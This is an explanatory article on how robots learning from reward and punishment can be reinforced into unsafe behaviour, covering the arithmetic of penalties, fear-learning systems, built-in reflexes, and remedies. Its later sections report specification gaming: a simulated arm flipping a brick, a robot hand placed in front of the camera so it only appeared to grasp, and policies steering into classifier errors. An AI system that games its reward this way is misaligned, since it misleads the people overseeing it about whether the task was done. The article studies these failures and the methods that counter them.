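# Reward and punishment in robots that learn: how unsafe behaviour gets reinforced and how it is kept out

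## How a robot learns from reward and punishment

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine acts, a program gives the result a numerical score, and a learning rule adjusts the machine so that actions with better scores become more frequent. Engineers use it to teach robots skills that are hard to write as instructions, such as walking over uneven ground or handling objects of unfamiliar shape. The robot can learn from the score alone, without anyone showing it the correct movement.

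Learning from reward and punishment carries two risks. The score may leave out something that people care about, and then the learning rule strengthens harmful behaviour that scores well. The robot also has to make mistakes to learn from them, and a mistake made with a metal arm could injure someone in the room.

### Two kinds of conditioning

The idea of learning from reward and punishment comes from experiments on animals, which psychologists sort into two kinds. In classical conditioning, a sign regularly comes before an event that happens whatever the animal does, and the animal starts to react to the sign. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a metronome that had come shortly before food. Similarly, a rabbit that hears a tone before each puff of air to its eye starts to close its inner eyelid at the tone, and the lid is fully shut at about the moment the puff arrives. In operant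 conditioning, the event depends on what the animal does and changes how often the animal does it again. A rat presses a lever more often if pressing brings a food pellet, and less often if it brings something unpleasant.

Reinforcement learning formalises operant conditioning. It also includes a form of classical conditioning, because most of its methods learn to predict how much future reward to expect. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, match prediction to classical conditioning and the improvement of behaviour to operant conditioning. They call the match a first approximation, because a rabbit in a classical conditioning experiment also acts when it shuts its eye, and most experiments involve both kinds of learning at once.

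Psychologists wrote down a rule for the forecasting half in 1972, and *On the origin of the reward function* gives it in its simplest form:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (what happened − old forecast)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the forecast. If a warning light always precedes a shock of size 1 and α is 0.3, the forecast attached to the light goes from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then about 0.66. Each step is smaller because less of the shock comes as a surprise. In the full version of the rule, the surprise depends on all the signs present together. So if a tone already predicts the air puff, the rabbit learns almost nothing from a light added later, even though the light precedes the puff just as reliably.

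The rule handles one trial at a time. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* recounts how Sutton and Barto extended it in the 1980s to events that unfold continuously. They made the forecast for each situation include the forecasts for the situations that follow, so a learner can come to predict harm from the sign just before it, and then from earlier signs.

### The terms, on a robot arm with a cup

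Picture a robot arm that has to carry a full cup from a counter to a table.

The **policy** is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. On the arm it would usually be a neural network that takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands many times a second. Each round of sensing and acting is one step.

The **reward** is a single number that arrives after each step. The designers decide how a program computes it. For the cup, they might choose −1 for every step, so that taking longer lowers the total, and a large negative number if the cup breaks. A negative reward for an unwanted outcome is a **penalty**, which is all "punishment" means here. An exercise by Sutton and Barto shows why the −1 matters. A maze robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and it never gets any better at escaping. Without a negative reward for each step, a quick escape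 and a slow one produce the same total reward.

The **return** is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, so an uneventful carry of 120 steps returns −120. For long tasks, designers often multiply later rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a −1,000 penalty for a breakage 100 steps ahead counts as only about −370, so a small immediate gain can more easily outweigh a large distant loss.

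The **value function** is a learned estimate of the return still to come from a given situation. If the robot is halfway to the table with a clear path, the estimate might be −60. If the cup is tilting over the edge of the counter, the estimate should be far lower, even though nothing has broken yet.

The **advantage** of an action is how much better it turned out than the value function's estimate. Suppose the estimate is −60, and the arm takes one step, which earns a reward of −1 and leads to a situation with an estimate of −50. The total is −51, which is 9 better than −60, so the advantage is +9 and the learning rule makes that movement more likely in that situation. If the cup had slipped, with a penalty of 1,000, the advantage would have been about −940, and the movement would have become much less likely.

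Each attempt is judged against the forecast, so the sign of the reward matters little. Every reward in the cup task is negative, but an attempt that returns −100 strengthens its movements if the forecast was −130 and weakens them if the forecast was −80. Unsafe behaviour is reinforced in the same way. Suppose the arm saves thirty steps by swinging the cup past somebody's face. If the reward has no penalty for this, the swing has a positive advantage, and the arm will do it more often.

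The last term is **exploration**, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. Policies commonly give each possible movement a probability, so the arm sometimes does something other than its current best guess. Without exploration, the arm would never find a shorter path over the sink, or learn by spilling that this path is a bad one.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without achieving what its designers wanted. It can happen in the cup task if a breakage ends the attempt and the designers set the penalty for it at only 50. Carrying the cup to the table then loses the robot about 100 in step penalties, while dropping it on the first step loses 51, so the learning rule will favour dropping it. *Designing societally beneficial Reinforcement Learning (RL) systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes the same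 failure in a maze, where a badly specified reward can lead a program to avoid the maze altogether because that takes the least time.

Designers may try to fix a reward by adding points for good intermediate steps, but this creates new gaps between the reward and what they want. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that earns points for taking pieces and may learn to take them even if it loses the game. They advise using the reward to specify what the designers want and putting hints about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the starting policy or value function.

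*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal treatment of how often a simplified reward can be safe. It compares the true reward, which captures what people want, with the proxy, which is the reward the robot gets. The proxy is unhackable if no change of policy that raises its expected return can lower the expected return on the true reward. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a plan that scores higher on the proxy never leaves the owner with fewer clean rooms.

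That second proxy is a lucky case. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. They acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, even though a real training run might never come near such a pair. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every robot will cheat, but it does mean that a designer can't rely on a little care to make a simplified reward safe.

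### What a physical body adds

The textbook picture of learning assumes that the world returns to a standard starting state after each attempt, as a video game does when the player loses a life. When the robot arm makes a mess, a person has to clean it up before the next attempt. Some outcomes can't be reset, such as coffee in a laptop, a stripped gear or a scalded hand. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) therefore call for safety during learning as well as from the finished policy in their review *Safe Learning in Robotics*, partly to avoid costly hardware failures.

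The arm also senses its surroundings imperfectly. Brunke and colleagues list noisy measurements, inexact models of how the robot moves, and loads of unknown weight. A full cup and an empty one may look alike to the camera. These problems also affect the reward, because a program cannot look up whether a real cup has arrived. It has to judge from sensors, often through a success detector (a classifier that decides from images whether the robot has completed one particular task), so anything that fools the sensors earns reward.

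A physical robot gets few trials, so a lot of robot training happens in simulators, which run faster than real time, break nothing and allow almost unlimited practice. But Sutton and Barto point out that designers often cannot simulate the world closely enough for the resulting policy to work well and safely outside the simulator, especially where people are involved. The robot has to do the remaining practice in the real world, one attempt at a time.

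### The price of a broken cup

Suppose the arm has found two routes to the table. The fast route takes 100 steps and breaks the cup in 5% of attempts. The careful route takes 140 steps and breaks it in 1%. Each step costs 1 and a breakage costs C. To keep the sums simple, assume that breakages happen at the very end, so the arm pays for all its steps either way. The expected returns are:

- fast route: −100 − 0.05C
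- careful route: −140 − 0.01C

The careful route has the higher average reward when −140 − 0.01C is greater than −100 − 0.05C, which simplifies to 0.04C > 40, or C > 1,000. If C is below 1,000, even a learning rule that works perfectly will settle on the route that breaks five times as many cups.

If the designers make C enormous, the arm may learn to leave the cup where it is. When each attempt times out after 200 steps, doing nothing returns only −200.

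| Cost of a breakage (C) | Fast route | Careful route | Never lifting the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −110 | −142 | −200 |
| 1,000 | −150 | −150 | −200 |
| 5,000 | −350 | −190 | −200 |
| 10,000 | −600 | −240 | −200 |

When C is above 6,000, the best policy is to stand still. The designers could add a bonus for delivery, but they would also have to set its size correctly.

The effect of each number also depends on the others. If the owner complains that the arm is slow and the designers double the amount deducted for each step, the penalty needed to make the arm take the careful route rises from 1,000 to 2,000. An unchanged penalty of 1,500, which used to be enough, now leads the arm to take the fast route.

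All of this assumes that the robot's estimates match the real failure rates, and with few trials they may not. A route that fails 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 attempts without a breakage. After such a run, the route is 40 steps quicker and has no drawbacks in the arm's experience. Even setting C to a million would make no difference, because the robot can't learn from a penalty until it has incurred it.

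A penalty does not forbid harm, because enough reward can outweigh it. In a textbook example from Sutton and Barto, a can-collecting robot earns 1 for each can and loses 3 when its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A policy that regularly strands the robot still earns more reward overall if it brings in more than three extra cans per rescue. Brunke and colleagues grade methods on three levels of safety and place penalties on the lowest, where the method only encourages the robot to respect a limit. Methods on the next level keep within the limit with a stated probability, and those on the top level guarantee it. A penalty is probably good enough for broken cups, but it is much harder to defend for an injury, because somebody has to decide how many saved steps the injury is worth.

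### Four places to weed out a bad outcome

Designers can step in at four points in the process, and the cases below illustrate them.

One way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to change the reward, by adding a penalty or repairing the program that computes the score. Lambert and colleagues give the examples of penalising a robot for using very large motor forces or for carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment. They note that it is hard to anticipate where along a path the crucial action will fall. A cup breaks when it hits the floor, for example, but the mistake may have been a loose grip forty steps earlier.

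Designers can also leave the reward unchanged and add a separate constraint to the learning, which caps how often a bad outcome may occur. A cap of 2% on breakages rules out the fast route, whatever the value of C.

Engineers can also steer a robot by choosing which past attempts to store and how to label them. Many robots keep a record of these attempts, and the learning rule uses it repeatedly. Lambert and colleagues stress that the policy, the stored data and the surroundings shape one another, so a change to any of them alters what the robot does later and makes the cause of a failure hard to trace. Editing the record can backfire if, for example, an engineer deletes every attempt that ended in a breakage. The record then shows the fast route scoring −100 and the careful route −140, with no evidence left against the fast route.

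The remaining option is to change the action itself. A safety filter can alter a command just before the motors carry it out, or a second controller can take over when the robot gets close to danger. Either can prevent harm while the policy is still bad, which makes them attractive during exploration, but the protection is only as good as the check for danger. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a training method in which a recovery controller takes over, reduces falls and so the chance of damaged hardware, but it depends on a hand-designed safe region and on a recovery controller that can fail.

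## Robots conditioned to anticipate harm

A penalty changes what a robot does after an accident. Animals also learn the signs that come before harm, and some engineers have tried to give robots the same ability so that they can act before the damage occurs. *SAFEL* (Rizzi Raymundo, 2017) describes a detailed attempt from the University of Kent, called Situation-Aware FEar Learning. The "fear" is a number in a program that rises when the sensor readings resemble those that came before earlier harm.

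### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The psychologists behind the 1972 rule for updating a forecast were Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. The full version, slightly simplified, reads:

change in V = α × (λ − sum of V)

V is the forecast attached to one sign, or cue, and measures how strongly that cue is linked to the harm. α is still the learning rate, and λ is 1 when the harm happens and 0 when it doesn't. The sum covers all the cues present at that moment, and only their V values change.

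Suppose a tone comes before a shock three times, and then the tone comes three times on its own. With a learning rate of 0.3, the link grows just as the warning light's forecast did, and then fades:

| Trial | Event | λ − V | Change in V | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tone, then shock | 1.00 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Tone, then shock | 0.70 | +0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | Tone, then shock | 0.49 | +0.15 | 0.66 |
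| 4 | Tone alone | −0.66 | −0.20 | 0.46 |
| 5 | Tone alone | −0.46 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| 6 | Tone alone | −0.32 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

Psychologists call the fading in the last three rows extinction.

The sum in the formula explains why the rabbit learned almost nothing from a light added to a familiar tone, an effect called blocking. After ten pairings, the tone's link is 0.97, so a new light gains only about 0.3 × 0.03, or 0.01, on the first trial, and little more on later trials. If the light and tone had appeared together from the start, each would have ended up near 0.5. Blocking would be useful in a robot because it stops the robot from learning to fear everything nearby when something already predicts the harm.

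### SAFEL's three modules

SAFEL has three modules, which Rizzi Raymundo modelled on the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's account of fear in the brain.

The amygdala module receives the current sensor readings. The designers decide beforehand which readings count as harmful, such as a collision or a low battery, and treat all others as neutral. A small neural network turns the readings into the module's output, a number between 0 and 1 called the adrenaline signal.

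The hippocampus module receives the adrenaline signal and the same sensor readings, this time unsorted. It cuts the stream of readings into overlapping stretches of fixed length, called situations, which lasted 15 seconds in the largest test. The module sends each situation to the working memory module as soon as it ends, without a label. It then sends the situation again, labelled "aversive" if the adrenaline signal rises above a set threshold, or "safe" if two more full situations pass without such a rise.

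The working memory module summarises each sensor's readings over a situation using their average, a measure of whether the signal was stronger early or late, and the number of peaks. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, trains on the labelled situations and then classifies each unlabelled one as safe or aversive. An aversive result goes to the robot's ordinary controller as a warning that harm may be close. The controller's designers decide how the robot should respond.

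### How a neutral cue gains its effect

The designers first train the amygdala module's network on the harmful inputs alone. Then they connect the neutral inputs with weights of zero, so that these have no influence at all. While the robot operates, the weight w of each neutral cue changes. Rizzi Raymundo's formula for the change simplifies to:

change in w = α × H × (τ × w_max − w)

H is the intensity of the harm at that moment. τ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the cue is from its usual level, which the module takes from the median of recent readings. Ordinary traffic noise is therefore not a strong cue for a robot in a noisy city, and the robot gradually adjusts if somebody moves it to the countryside. w_max is the weight at which the cue alone would drive the network as hard as the harm does. Once w gets close to w_max, the cue can raise the adrenaline signal without any harm.

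When a cue is at full strength, w_max is 1 and α × H is 0.3, three pairings produce weights of 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66, exactly as in the Rescorla-Wagner table. But SAFEL doesn't use that rule. Its rule belongs to the Hebbian family, which strengthens connections between things that are active at the same time. The two rules behave differently in every other case:

| Event | Rescorla-Wagner | SAFEL's amygdala module |
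|---|---|---|
| Cue and harm together | Link strengthens | Link strengthens |
| Cue without harm | Link weakens | No change |
| Harm without cue | No change | Link weakens |
| New cue beside an established one | Learns almost nothing | Learns at full speed |

SAFEL's formula multiplies by H, so nothing changes while the robot is unharmed. It also doesn't sum over the cues, so it produces no blocking.

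### Tests on wheels, on a humanoid and in goal

Rizzi Raymundo first tested an earlier version of the amygdala mechanism on a simulated Pioneer 2, a two-wheeled robot, with the network driving the wheels directly. The network had learned to turn away when one of five touch sensors registered a collision. In the first minute of a five-minute run, the robot ignored a key that a person pressed from time to time. In the second minute the person pressed the key at every collision. After that the robot slowed down whenever the person pressed the key, and slowed more for higher-numbered keys. In the fourth minute the collisions continued without the key, and by the fifth the robot was ignoring the key again.

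A second experiment needed no human trainer. The robot's 16 distance sensors did not affect its steering at first, and it had to learn to link their readings to its collisions. Rizzi Raymundo tried five learning rates in two arenas and ran each setting 30 times. In the open arena, a rate of 0.001 cut collisions by about half, and higher rates cut them by more than 90%. At a rate of 0.1, the robot needed only one collision to learn.

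A narrow corridor with dead ends was harder. At a rate of 0.001, the robot sometimes wedged itself in a corner and kept bumping until the run ended. At high rates it rarely touched a wall, but it spent so long turning that it had less time to explore.

The next tests left out the amygdala module and used recordings from a physical NAO, a small humanoid robot, with darkness standing in for harm. Before each dark spell, an experimenter showed the robot a printed marker and then a human face, each for about five seconds. The recordings also contained harmless sequences in which the face came before the marker, both appeared at once, only one appeared, or neither did, so the system had to learn the order of events as well as the events themselves. Rizzi Raymundo spliced the recordings into ten datasets, each equivalent to about four and a half hours with 28 dark spells, and replayed them to SAFEL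 without the robot ever acting on the warnings.

The average score was 0.67 on the F-measure, which combines the share of harms that a system predicts with the share of its warnings that are correct. Neither an irrelevant sound sensor nor changing the length of a situation between 20 and 40 seconds made a significant difference. The gap between the face and the darkness had a significant effect, though it was small on average. The effect was clearest in 20-second situations, where the score without the sound sensor was about 0.75 with a gap of 5 or 10 seconds and 0.63 with a gap of 15 seconds. With the 15-second gap, the marker had dropped out of the 20-second window, which left only the face, and the tree was learning to classify the same pattern as both safe and aversive.

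All three modules worked together only in a robot football simulation. A goalkeeper faced a lone striker and had to decide whether to run out for the ball. Conceding a goal or colliding with an opponent for a prolonged time counted as harm. The neutral cues were five distances between the players, the ball and the goal, plus whether the goalkeeper was staggering or had fallen. For each of four opposing teams, SAFEL trained on 315 simulated attacks and was tested on 135 others. The scores below are F2, which gives missed harms more weight than false alarms.

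| Opposing striker | Training attacks ending in harm | SAFEL | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: aggressive in chasing the ball and rebounds | 68% | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| B: aggressive in chasing the ball | 44% | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| C: aggressive on rebounds | 32% | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| D: hard shot | 72% | 0.52 | 0.16 |

These scores are far better than chance, but chance is a low bar. Random guessing was also the only comparison in this test.

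Rizzi Raymundo then let the warnings steer the goalkeeper, which ran for the ball when SAFEL predicted harm and otherwise stayed in goal. Against all four teams, it conceded fewer goals but had more collisions than with its standard behaviour. Running out puts the goalkeeper on a collision course with the striker. Collisions were also one of the two harms that SAFEL had learned to predict, and its warning doesn't distinguish between the two, so a goalkeeper warned of a collision would run towards the striker. Rizzi Raymundo argues that choosing the response is a job for the controller's designers, and that conceding fewer goals without any tuning is encouraging. That is fair, but the job is much harder when the warning doesn't identify the type of harm.

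### Pain as a penalty and as a sensation

SAFEL does not specify how a robot should use a harm signal when learning movements. Designers can subtract the signal from the reward, or they can give it to the policy as another sensor reading, much as a person feels a pan getting hot and shifts their grip. Navarro Guerrero compared the two approaches in a 2016 University of Hamburg thesis, *Neurocomputational Mechanisms for Adaptive Self-Preservative Robot Behaviour*.

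The robot had to learn which joint movements would bring its hand to a target point. It learned with CACLA, an actor-critic method in which one network, the actor, is the policy and another, the critic, is the value function. CACLA changes the actor only when an action turns out better than the critic predicted, and then moves the actor towards that action. Navarro Guerrero trained versions with reward alone, with reward and punishment, with reward and a pain-like input, and with all three. The score was the total distance by which the hand missed its targets in a separate test.

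*Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) compared a pain-like input with the usual form of punishment. With the pain-like input, learning depended less on the network's random starting weights, and the trained robot reached more accurately, with shorter movements and less of the pain signal. Punishment tended to make all of these worse.

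The learning method may explain part of the difference. In CACLA, punishing an action only lowers the critic's forecast, which can make mediocre actions look good by comparison. It doesn't train the actor to avoid the punished action. A pain-like input, by contrast, gives the policy information about its present state before it chooses the next movement. The result may not carry over to methods that learn directly from bad outcomes, such as those in which a negative advantage makes a movement less likely.

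Navarro Guerrero then moved from sensing harm to anticipating it, using sounds as cues. A sound may end before the pain-like input begins, so the system needs some memory of it. This memory came from an echo state network, which has fixed internal connections and feedback loops that keep traces of recent inputs in its activity for a while. A model of Pavlovian conditioning, in which a dopamine-like signal controls the learning, then linked those traces to the pain-like input. SAFEL solves the same problem by storing whole situations and labelling them later, which is easier to inspect, but the designer has to choose a long enough window.

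### Where learned fear goes wrong

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the link between a cue and harm weakens each time the cue appears and the robot escapes, because no harm followed the cue. Eventually the robot stops avoiding the harm, gets hurt, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, Rizzi Raymundo chose a rule for SAFEL under which the amygdala module weakens a link only when harm arrives without the cue.

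The drawback is that the module can't distinguish a cue that has become harmless from one that the robot is successfully avoiding. If somebody pads a wall that used to damage the robot, the learned link between the wall and damage remains until the robot is damaged somewhere else.

The decision tree has the opposite weakness. It retrains on a fixed number of the most recent situations so that the robot can adapt to a new place. But if the robot steers away early enough to keep the adrenaline signal low, the hippocampus module labels the situation safe, and the record gradually fills with safe examples. The cycle that Rizzi Raymundo kept out of the first module can therefore recur in the third. A rare danger can also drop out of the record just because it hasn't happened lately, a problem for many robots that learn from stored experience.

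Fear can also spread to harmless things. The simulated Pioneer may, for example, drive head-on into a wall while another wall runs close along its left side. Its left-hand distance sensors are active during the collision, so the robot links their activity to a frontal crash. From then on it reverses whenever something is close on its left, when it should turn right.

Rizzi Raymundo calls such links superstitions and prevents them with a hand-written table that sets how strongly each cue may connect to each kind of harm. The table for the Pioneer let each distance sensor connect only to the nearest touch sensors. This works when the designer already knows which cues matter, but the designer can't fill in the table for a danger nobody foresaw, which is where learning would be most valuable.

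A false link in the amygdala module also affects the hippocampus module, which labels situations by the adrenaline signal. A learned cue can raise that signal without any injury, so the situations that came before the false alarm also count as aversive, and the tree learns to predict them. Rizzi Raymundo defends some excess fear because, for an animal in the wild, fleeing from something harmless is much less harmful than ignoring a predator. The argument holds if the avoiding action does little harm, but when the goalkeeper runs out at a false alarm, it leaves the goal empty.

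The most basic difficulty is that the robot has to be hurt before it can learn. In a typical replay of the NAO recordings, SAFEL predicted none of the dark spells in the first third of the data, roughly an hour and a half. Rizzi Raymundo compares the robot to a young animal that touches fire once or twice and then avoids it, and notes that designers can train SAFEL before they release the robot. The comparison suits bumps and darkness, which a robot can survive many times, but not a staircase, where the first fall may destroy it.

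### Reflexes that need no lesson

Designers can build in protection against staircases. Bertoni's master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *Instinct and reflex inspired safety mechanisms for adaptive robots*, does this in simulation for the Thymio, a small wheeled robot steered by a neural network. In every second period of operation, the program changes the network's weights at random and keeps the changes if the robot scores better on driving fast, driving straight and staying away from obstacles. Random changes can easily produce a network that drives the robot off an edge, so the robot needs protection most while it is trying out new behaviour.

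Bertoni added five reflexes, none of which involves any learning:

- At an edge, the robot backs away.
- Close to an obstacle, it slows down but doesn't stop, because a robot with a different task might need to approach objects to pick them up.
- After too long at full speed, it slows down to let its motors cool.
- In a dangerously hot or cold area, it backs out.
- On a steep tilt, it stops climbing.

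Each reflex produces a velocity. The program adds these velocities to the one from the neural network and drives the wheels with the sum. This makes it easy to add reflexes to an existing controller, but the network's output can outweigh them. The edge reflex pushes backwards at the robot's maximum speed, so if the network's velocity is full speed ahead, the two cancel out and the robot stops at the edge instead of backing away.

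The reflexes kept the robot going for longer in an arena with a hole, and it hit obstacles more slowly, though Bertoni describes this only in words and doesn't count falls. At first the robot drove backwards over the edge because the Thymio has ground sensors only at the front, so Bertoni added sensors at the back. Even then it sometimes fell because it detected the edge only when it was very close, and Bertoni suggests a stronger or longer push. The heat and tilt reflexes assume that the robot is moving forwards, so they fail when it reverses into a hot area or up a ramp. A built-in reflex can protect the robot without it having to be harmed first, but only from dangers that the designer thought of and the sensors can detect in time.

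Djordje Grbic and Sebastian Risi tried to keep learning agents safe without writing the safeguards by hand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020), they paired a network that learns during the agent's lifetime with an "instinct" network that doesn't. The instinct, shaped beforehand by an evolutionary process, could damp or alter the learning network's exploratory actions. In a simple two-dimensional navigation task with forbidden zones, the agents learned to reach new targets without entering the zones, and did better than agents that had the same kind of preparation but no instinct.

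A year later, in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi trained the instinct on a task where mistakes were harmless, then moved it to others. On the new tasks, the agents broke far fewer safety limits during training than an ordinary learner and performed about as well. Recovery policies for walking robots work on a similar principle.

In both studies, earlier agents still make the mistakes, but in a simulator. Designers still have to define the harmful states, because the instinct learns from a signal that marks them. The instinct is also trained only on the hazards in its practice tasks, so a robot that relies on it is safe from a staircase only if the simulator included something similar.

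## Robots that satisfied the signal and not the task

Rewards depend on somebody's definition just as much as harm signals do, and some robots have earned the reward without doing the task.

### A brick, a vacuum cleaner and a hand

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When the arm earned a reward only for a finished stack, it learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack two bricks. They therefore added smaller rewards for the stages along the way. At each step the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, or 1 for a finished stack.

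Researchers designing rewards for a robot arm that stacked bricks ran into several failures. In one, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm flipped the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick turns upside down. A fuller reward would also check that the top face is above the bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the other brick. They point out that it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

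In another failure, the arm picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 90 steps left. Holding on earns 0.25 per step, or 22.5 in total. Letting go earns about 90 if the brick lands in place, and close to nothing if it falls and the arm can't recover it. Letting go earns more on average only if it works more than a quarter of the time, and an arm that has barely practised stacking won't succeed that often.

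Popov and colleagues eventually found intermediate rewards that worked, but they also found a way to do without them. They started the attempts at points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm often began close to a finished stack. Rewarding only the finished stack was then enough, and every training run succeeded within a million steps. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints somewhere other than the reward. The method requires a working controller, or a person who can demonstrate the task, to provide the starting points.

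The story of a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards is much less well supported. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, quotes a tweet about it by somebody posting as Custard Smingleigh, but gives no video, paper or measurements. The owner reportedly connected a neural network to a Roomba, rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to reverse, because it has no bumpers at the back. The mechanism is plausible, because a robot would receive no penalty for backing into a chair leg if its only bumper sensors were at the front. Bertoni's simulated Thymio had a similar gap in its sensing when it reversed over an edge.

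The same list includes a line-following Lego robot that Peter Vamplew described in a 2004 paper. The robot could only turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned rewards for staying on the track. It learned to travel backwards along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, which let it avoid the curve ahead.

In the third famous case, the reward was learned from human judgments instead of written by hand. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each pair. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot trained this way that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

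Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the details of the method. A neural network, the reward model, scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for two clips are A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

e^A / (e^A + e^B)

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made, and the policy then learns from the network's scores.

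The method allows for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This accounts for occasional slips in either direction, but not for misjudgments of the hand, because everyone who looks through that camera makes the same mistake and the reward model learns it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

| Case | Where it happened | Evidence |
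|---|---|---|
| Flipped brick | Simulation | The designers' own paper, in one sentence, with a video |
| Backwards vacuum cleaner | A physical robot, according to its owner | A tweet |
| Hand in front of the camera | Simulation | OpenAI's short account, with an animation |

Krakovna and colleagues credit the hand example to Christiano and colleagues, but the conference version of that paper does not include it. So none of the three examples is a well-documented failure on a physical robot. Better evidence comes from robots that learn from camera images.

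### How a classifier becomes a reward

The simulator gave Popov's program the exact position of each brick. A real arm has to work this out from its sensors, so engineers have put accelerometers on doors and used thermal cameras to track liquids. Each new task needs new equipment, which a success detector avoids by learning from photographs.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, set out the basic recipe. A person collects some images of the finished task and some of the unfinished task. A neural network learns to output p, the probability that an image shows success. As the robot practises, it receives log p for each new camera image as its reward:

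| Classifier's probability of success (p) | Reward (log p) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.6 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 |

The reward, log p, never rises above zero, so the robot does best by making the camera image look like success as soon as possible and keeping it that way. The reward often increases gradually as the arm gets closer to the goal, which helps the robot find its way. But neural networks tend to jump abruptly from "no" to "yes", so Singh and colleagues also trained theirs on blended images, where a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image, for example, gets the label 0.7. This helped greatly on two of their three simulated tasks and slightly hurt the other.

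A classifier can represent goals that are awkward to write as a formula. In one task, the robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, and it usually chose the nearest. In another, it had to drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles. For comparison, Singh and colleagues also trained the arm on a hand-written reward, the distance between the gripper and a target position, and gave it only the gripper's position as input. Pictures of the physical robot in the paper show that the gripper went straight to the target, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box.

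### Why the policy ends up where the classifier is wrong

A classifier is reliable on images like the ones it was trained on, but on other images its output can be almost anything, including a confident "yes".

Suppose a classifier wrongly reports success for one in every thousand unusual arm positions. It will probably seem excellent when tested on random images. But a robot that tries 10,000 such positions will encounter about ten errors, each with a large positive advantage. The robot therefore returns to them, is rewarded again, and soon spends much of its time in a position where the classifier is wrong. The classifier hasn't changed, but its error rate on the images the robot produces has risen from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

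In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. It learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 while the object stayed off the marker. The classifier's failure examples included no images of that movement. To rule out such behaviour in advance, a person would have to supply failure images from every part of the space that the robot might visit.

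Reward models that learn from choices between clips have the same problem. In one test on video games, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model all its feedback at the start of training. A program that knew the real score made the choices in place of people. On Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on for an extremely long time. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns, because the policy keeps reaching situations the earlier feedback didn't cover.

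### Asking about the most convincing images

Singh and colleagues built this kind of feedback into their method. At regular intervals, the program picks the image with the highest probability of success from those collected since its last question. It asks a person whether the image shows success, adds the labelled image to the training set, and updates the classifier.

Singh and colleagues found that the usual advice for choosing questions, which is to ask about the images on which the classifier is least certain, didn't work very well. The classifier must not report success where there is none, because training steers the policy towards those errors, but it doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. A high-scoring image is either a real success, which is rare and worth having as an example, or an error that the robot is about to exploit.

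They combined the questions with an automatic method called VICE (variational inverse control with events). VICE treats the images the robot gathers during practice as examples of failure, without anyone having to label them, and keeps retraining the classifier on them. If the policy drifts to a strange position that scores well, images of that position soon count as failures and the score drops.

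VICE also counts the robot's images of real successes as failures, so it needs a large set of genuine success images to compensate, sometimes several thousand. The questions reduce this number by finding new successes in the robot's experience. In the combined method, only the "yes" answers add anything, since an image that gets a "no" already counts as a failure.

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on a physical Sawyer arm that worked only from camera images. They gave it 80 photographs of successful outcomes for each task.

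| | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice time | 90 minutes | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Questions to the person | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Success with a plain classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success with questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Success with VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Success with both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

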